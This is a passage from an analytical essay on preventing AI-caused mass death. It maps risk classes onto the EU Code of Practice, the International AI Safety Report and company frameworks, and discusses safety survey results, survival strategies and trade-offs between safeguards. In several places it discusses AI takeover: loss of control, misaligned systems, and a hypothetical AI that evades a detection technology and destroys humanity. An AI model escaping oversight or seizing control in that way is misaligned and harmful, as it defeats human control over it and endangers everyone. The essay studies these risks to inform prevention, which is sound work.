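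Resilience is less useful against omnicide than against extinction. A network of shelters holding 10,000 people might save the species, but almost everyone would still die. Someone who also wants to avoid disasters that kill millions has a further reason to favour prevention over resilience, since prevention saves those people too.

### What regulators and companies already cover

Before funding a safeguard, it helps to know which classes of scenario others are already working on. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to be obeying the law.

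The Code has two tracks, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. On one, developers look for any systemic risks that their models might create. On the other, they must always assess four:

- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* attacks or accidents;
- *loss of control*;
- *cyber offence*, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- *harmful manipulation* of large populations or important decision-makers.

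According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer has to keep adding safeguards and reassessing an unacceptable risk until it is acceptable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, covers a wider range of risks. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

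Companies also publish their own frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July names four capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and one AI that automates research quickly enough to upset the global balance of power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four risks as the EU.

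None of these documents sorts risks by who intended to kill, so matching them to the five classes takes some interpretation:

| Class | *Code of Practice for GPAI* | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Weapons accidents; economic and environmental risks only as examples | Malfunctions, jobs, human autonomy | No separate threshold | Weapons accidents |
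| States | Only as possible users of a model | Only as possible users of a model | State-backed users and thieves; the balance of power | Only as possible users of a model |
| Institutions | Concentration of power, only as an example | No separate category | Insiders, including the chief executive | No separate category |
| Individuals | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI | Loss of control | Loss of control | Misaligned systems | Loss of control |

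The documents agree most on individuals and AI. The largest gap is the war over red lines, in which a government deliberately automates its own weapons. The gap exists partly because the Code and the company frameworks are for developers, who can refuse to supply a military but cannot rewrite its rules of engagement. Treaties would have to fill it, and governments have made little progress on them.

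Institutions receive uneven coverage. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict and monitor even their own chief executives, so that no insider can use the technology to cause a catastrophe. This is an unusually direct response to the danger in the robotics story. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all such recommendations if its competitors don't. The EU also includes senior management in its definition of insider threats, but it mentions concentration of power only in a long list of examples that developers draw on when looking for further risks.

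The farming story has the weakest coverage in the two company frameworks. A developer could identify it on the EU's open-ended track, since the Code mentions economic security, cascading harm and irreversible harm, but nothing requires the developer to do so. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. They must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A permanent loss of farmland would be irremediable, but nobody knows how to measure one model's contribution to it. A slow danger with many causes could therefore fail these criteria however severe it was.

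Official lists seem to influence what companies cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. The company's newer framework, designed to meet legal requirements, adds harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory. Companies that choose their own lists can leave out more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft 13% for its selection of known risks, partly because its framework left out persuasion and loss of control without enough justification.

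Coverage on paper is weak evidence of how safe the models are. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers on the EU's four risks, using tests such as whether a model gives useful help with a chemical attack. Overall scores range from 73.5 (B+) for Anthropic to 17.9 (F+) for Mistral. The thresholds in these documents are also far below omnicide. OpenAI counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

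### Where safety specialists want more effort

In the February 2026 summit survey, the 59 people who estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment also said which dangers should receive more or less of the field's resources. They answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

The clearest preference was for more work on humans using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. This topic scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. People who expected AI to be able to do nearly all human jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

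The respondents may still have considered misalignment important despite its negative score, because the question was about changes to current spending and alignment already receives a large share. The danger they ranked highest also falls in the states and institutions classes, which the official lists cover poorly. One respondent reasoned this way, arguing that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism but were more likely to contribute to authoritarian rule than to prevent it.

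Respondents chose up to three fields that they thought needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy, and US-China relations were among the most common choices. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen.

These results are a weak guide for funders. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos at the summit had stressed the danger of human takeover. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also found the question ambiguous, since some respondents may have wanted the whole budget to grow while others were dividing a fixed sum. And a human takeover might not kill many people, so the survey does not show how respondents would divide money for preventing omnicide.

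### What each survival story recommends

A funder could instead ask which route to survival looks most promising. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each of their four survival stories calls for a different strategy:

- *Technical plateau:* AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, so researchers should concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation and enfeeblement.
- *Cultural plateau:* campaigners should use AI accidents to win support for a ban.
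- *Alignment:* researchers should work on AI systems' goals, and people should treat the systems as partners, perhaps with rights, so that they have less reason to fight. Investment in space could reduce competition for resources.
- *Oversight:* developers should try very hard to prevent accidents, and invest in tools that detect and disable dangerous systems.

The second and fourth strategies conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so the public is not alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They argue that if the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

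They therefore suggest that people who hope for a ban should support making developers pay for accidents rather than requiring a licence before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accidents that could lead to a ban. They do not conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since preventing it may barely affect the chance of a ban and would certainly spare its victims.

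Choosing weaker safety rules on these grounds would be unwise, because a disaster would harm people and nobody can predict whether it would lead to a ban, a cover-up or an arms race. The public's attention can also be won without an accident. Coxon's resignation was enough for Senator Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development. Cappelen and colleagues include near-accidents among the events that campaigners could use, and publicising those seems a much better way to pursue a ban.

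### Stories that are vivid but unlikely

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of terrorists who practise ending the world in a simulator is more memorable than a gradual change in land use. A funder could easily spend more on preventing such an attack than its probability justifies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three visions of AI's future, including one of extinction and one of abundance, and finds that each has its own implications for governance. This finding is evidence that stories influence which policies people propose, but not that the most vivid story has the most influence.

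Detail makes the problem worse. If a story needs five things to happen in turn, each with an 80% chance, it has only a 33% chance of coming true as told. Yet readers who find every step believable may think the whole story is likely.

Refusing to tell stories would not solve this, because people would remember scenes from films instead. It is better to estimate the probability of the whole class, including versions nobody has written down, and to check each stage of a story separately. Telling one story for each class also helps a little, since it makes readers consider dull dangers as well as dramatic ones.

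### Safeguards that make another class worse

The easiest way to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists might be to let only one company or government agency run the most capable models. But that would also give its leaders an enormous advantage if they wanted to seize power. Suppose that, in the invented figures, central control halves the risk from individuals from 1% to 0.5% but doubles the combined risk from states and institutions from 1.5% to 3%. The total risk then rises from 7.5% to 8.5%.

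Spreading the power to prevent omnicide among many parties is not automatically safer, because more of them could then misuse or lose control of a dangerous model. A compromise would be to restrict public access to such models and have several independent bodies monitor whoever runs them. Anthropic's proposal to monitor chief executives is a step in this direction, but its effectiveness depends on who does the monitoring and whether they can overrule the chief executive who pays them.

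Resilience involves similar conflicts. *No Place to Hide* reviews which parts of the world could best withstand disasters such as nuclear wars, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and finds that no place is resilient against all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, partly because isolation and self-sufficiency help, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. In Critch and Tsimerman's war story, however, self-sufficiency makes countries more ready to fight. Ending a country's foreign trade might therefore make war more likely, though stocking food for a nuclear winter probably would not.

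Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that holding people responsible for creating risks discourages them from doing so, but also gives them a reason to hide the risks they have already created. This matters for a scheme based on intent because it draws attention to culprits. A regulator might get more warnings by treating a company that reports its own near-accident more leniently than a company that conceals one.

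Because of these conflicts, people should estimate each safeguard's effect on all five classes before adopting it, but they need not give up on these safeguards.

### Harms that are already happening

Some critics think that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is harming now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who questioned in 2023 how much serious attention worries about existential risk deserve. It adds that academics have examined such criticism much less than the media have.

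The EU negotiations partly support the critics. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the Code should focus on extreme dangers or give other risks equal weight. The four risks that developers must always assess are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and barely cover fundamental rights. Discrimination and privacy appear only among the examples for the open-ended track, alongside concentration of power. So a short mandatory list can crowd out present harms, although this one also crowded out concentration of power, which is part of the route to omnicide.

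The best reply is that many safeguards serve both purposes. Better disease surveillance saves lives in ordinary epidemics, and people who lose their jobs and political influence to AI are worse off long before anyone starves. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight if it faces a threat of extinction.

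This reply has limits. Audits for biased hiring would do almost nothing to stop an engineered plague, and officials who spend time on the audits have less time to work on preventing the plague. In such cases people have to compare the harms directly, and they cannot use a classification of omnicides to do so because it leaves out the other harms.

### Whether to publish scenarios at all

Scenarios could help cause what they describe. A government that reads about rivals with automated armies may automate its own to avoid falling behind. Language models learn from published text, so they might also imitate the murderous machines in stories. Critch and Tsimerman hope their work will not weaken positive self-fulfilling prophecies about AI, and believe people can acknowledge the bad futures and still avoid them.

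Publishing the scenarios can help or harm, depending mostly on who reads them. The war story could encourage an arms race, but it also gives each government a reason to negotiate by showing that its own red lines could destroy it. For language models, five more stories add little to a century of science fiction about hostile robots, and a worried developer can leave them out of the training data. Secrecy would also keep people who might object to automated weapons from hearing why they should.

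The danger of giving attackers ideas calls for more care, because a single reader acting on them could be enough to cause harm. A sensible limit is to publish the general route but not the technical details needed to follow it. Critch and Tsimerman's stories stay within that limit. They mention a lethal pathogen without saying which one or how to make it. The idea in them that would most help a terrorist is probably rehearsing in a simulated world, but companies that sell simulations also need to know about it to look for customers who are trying it.
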